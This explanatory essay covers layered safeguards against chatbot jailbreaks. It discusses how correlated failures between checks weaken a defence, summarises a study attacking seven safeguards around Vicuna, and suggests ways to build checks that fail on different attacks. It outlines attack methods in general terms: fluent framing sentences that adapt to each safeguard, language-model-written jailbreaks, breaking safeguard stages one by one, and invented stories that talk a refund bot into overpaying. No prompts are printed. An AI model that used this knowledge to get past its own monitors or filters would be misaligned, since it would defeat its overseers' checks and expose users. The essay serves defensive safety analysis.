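Suppose a chatbot has two checks, each of which misses 10 percent of jailbreak attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the attacker succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for checks that aren't independent. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the joint miss rate is

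p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first check misses 100. An independent second check would catch 90 of those, but one with this correlation catches only 45. The table gives the rate for other cases.

| Correlation between misses | Each check misses 10% | Each check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
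| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two checks raises the rate at which both miss proportionally more when the checks are good than when they are poor. Compared with independent checks, a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that rate when each check misses 10 percent of the time, but multiplies it by 11 when each misses 1 percent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about protective barriers. When each barrier rarely fails, even an uncommon cause that defeats both can account for most of the remaining risk.

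The correlation between two checks' misses can also be misleading if the checks differ in strength. Suppose one misses 10 percent of attempts and the other 1 percent. If the weaker check misses everything that the stronger one misses, it adds no protection, yet the correlation is only 0.30 (calculated). A defender learns more from the share of the first check's misses that the second check catches.

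Two checks wrongly block more harmless requests when their false alarms are independent, because a request has to pass both. If each check wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless requests, two independent checks together block 9.75 percent, while two whose false alarms have a correlation of 0.5 block about 7.4 percent. The ideal pair would therefore miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

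Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. They compared seven methods with seven ways such methods can fail. They note that if all the methods failed under the same conditions, using several together would protect no better than using one.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Developers often combine safeguards, hoping each will catch what the others miss. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, researchers had recommended this without measuring whether any pair of safeguards fails on different inputs.

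Researchers placed seven safeguards around a version of Vicuna with 7 billion weights. One filtered out improbable text, and another flagged unusual tokens. A separate guard model classified both requests and answers. Two probes examined Vicuna's activations, and a system prompt encouraged refusals. The last safeguard, like SmoothLLM, altered copies of the prompt and took a vote. The main attack surrounded each of 100 harmful requests with combinations of fluent framing sentences and adapted to the safeguard in place.

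This attack succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguard. The guard model cut that to 3 percent, and the vote cut it to 65 percent. The other five safeguards differ from one another, but none clearly reduced the success rate, which stayed between 72 and 75 percent. Some of them had worked well against other attacks. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with an optimized suffix but none of the fluent prompts, and one of the probes blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent prompts.

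Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested whether the attack got the same requests past different safeguards. The attack involves chance, so they first ran it repeatedly on Vicuna alone. The results of two such runs had a correlation of about 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered. For pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which they could not distinguish from that baseline. Adjusting for how easily Vicuna answered each request removed 71 percent of the association. The overlap therefore seems to come mostly from the model that the safeguards surround, not from similarities between particular safeguards.

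These correlations can't go directly into the joint-miss formula, which assumes that both checks receive the same prompt, because the attacker wrote new prompts for each safeguard. A prompt that gets past the filter might fail against the guard model, even if both safeguards eventually let the same request through. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations of safeguards directly, the success rate was higher than predicted from separate measurements of the safeguards in every comparison precise enough to tell. The combination also wrongly refused 83 percent of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60 percent.

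The guard model's own protection depended on the attack. When a language model wrote and revised the jailbreaks, 19 percent got past the guard, even though this attack used about a thirtieth of the search effort. Vicuna is old and small, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Adding up separate test results will probably remain a problem, since an attacker can adapt to the whole combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a study in which McKenzie and co-authors defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

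The safeguards of current models differ by developer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, with and without expert guidance. It found many in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none doesn't prove that none exist, but the results show that models from different companies can have very different weaknesses.

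Requiring both Claude and Grok to approve a request protects better than Claude alone only if Grok catches something that Claude misses. A count of universal jailbreaks for each model can't show whether Grok does. If the public can use either model, an attacker can choose the weaker one.

### What would make two checks fail on different attacks

Adding a second university didn't make failures independent in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and adding a second company or programming language didn't do so in Ron and colleagues' version. Knight and Leveson also describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, all written by the same person, and they called its independence "syntactic only". Two classifiers trained on different wordings of one policy have the same limitation, because anything the policy overlooks is missing from both.

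Checks that rely on different signals are less likely to fail together. In the collider example, engineers can detect a cooling failure from the coolant's flow, pressure or temperature, so one faulty sensor need not hide the failure. For a chatbot, one check could classify the request and another the answer, which must contain the forbidden information for the attack to succeed, whatever story the attacker tells. This works best if the second check receives only the answer. If it also reads the conversation, the story that got past the first check may get past the second too.

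Giving classifiers different written rules could also help. Suppose one checks whether the user has a legitimate purpose, and the other checks whether an answer contains complete instructions for making a weapon. A false claim to be a teacher might get past the first but wouldn't affect the second. If the attacker asks for one harmless-looking step at a time, the second might pass every answer, while the first might detect the harmful purpose. None of the experiments above tested classifiers with different rules, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

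Training a second check on different data should help if that data contains attacks missing from the first check's training data. Using another company's data may not help, since the models Kim and colleagues studied made similar mistakes across companies. Knight and Leveson recommended studying how systems fail together and then deliberately changing the designs, as hardware engineers do, instead of relying on chance to make them different.

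### Repair instead of diversity

A defender who knows about a shared flaw can remove it. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and a customer invents a sad story to get $4,000 back on a $400 camera. The owner could require a second company's model to approve each refund, so the customer would need a story that persuades both models. Or the owner could add a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund larger than the recorded payment. The story might still persuade every model, but the customer couldn't get more than $400.

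Such a rule works because the code doesn't need to interpret the story. Xu and colleagues list hand-written rules among the ways to screen requests before they reach a model and answers before they reach the user. These rules suit actions with precise limits, such as payments or access to files, but they can't be used to determine whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a student or a poisoner.

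Where no exact rule exists, a developer can try to remove the ability itself. A model that has never learned how to make a particular poison can't explain it, whatever role it is asked to play. The most direct way is to leave the information out of the training data, though the model might still work it out from related knowledge. Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge after training. Its supporters proposed it as an addition to refusal training, but Goel and colleagues cite work by Łucki and co-authors that found the two functionally similar. If unlearning only suppresses knowledge without removing it, attackers can try to get around it too, and it may fail on the same jailbreaks as the refusals it was meant to back up.
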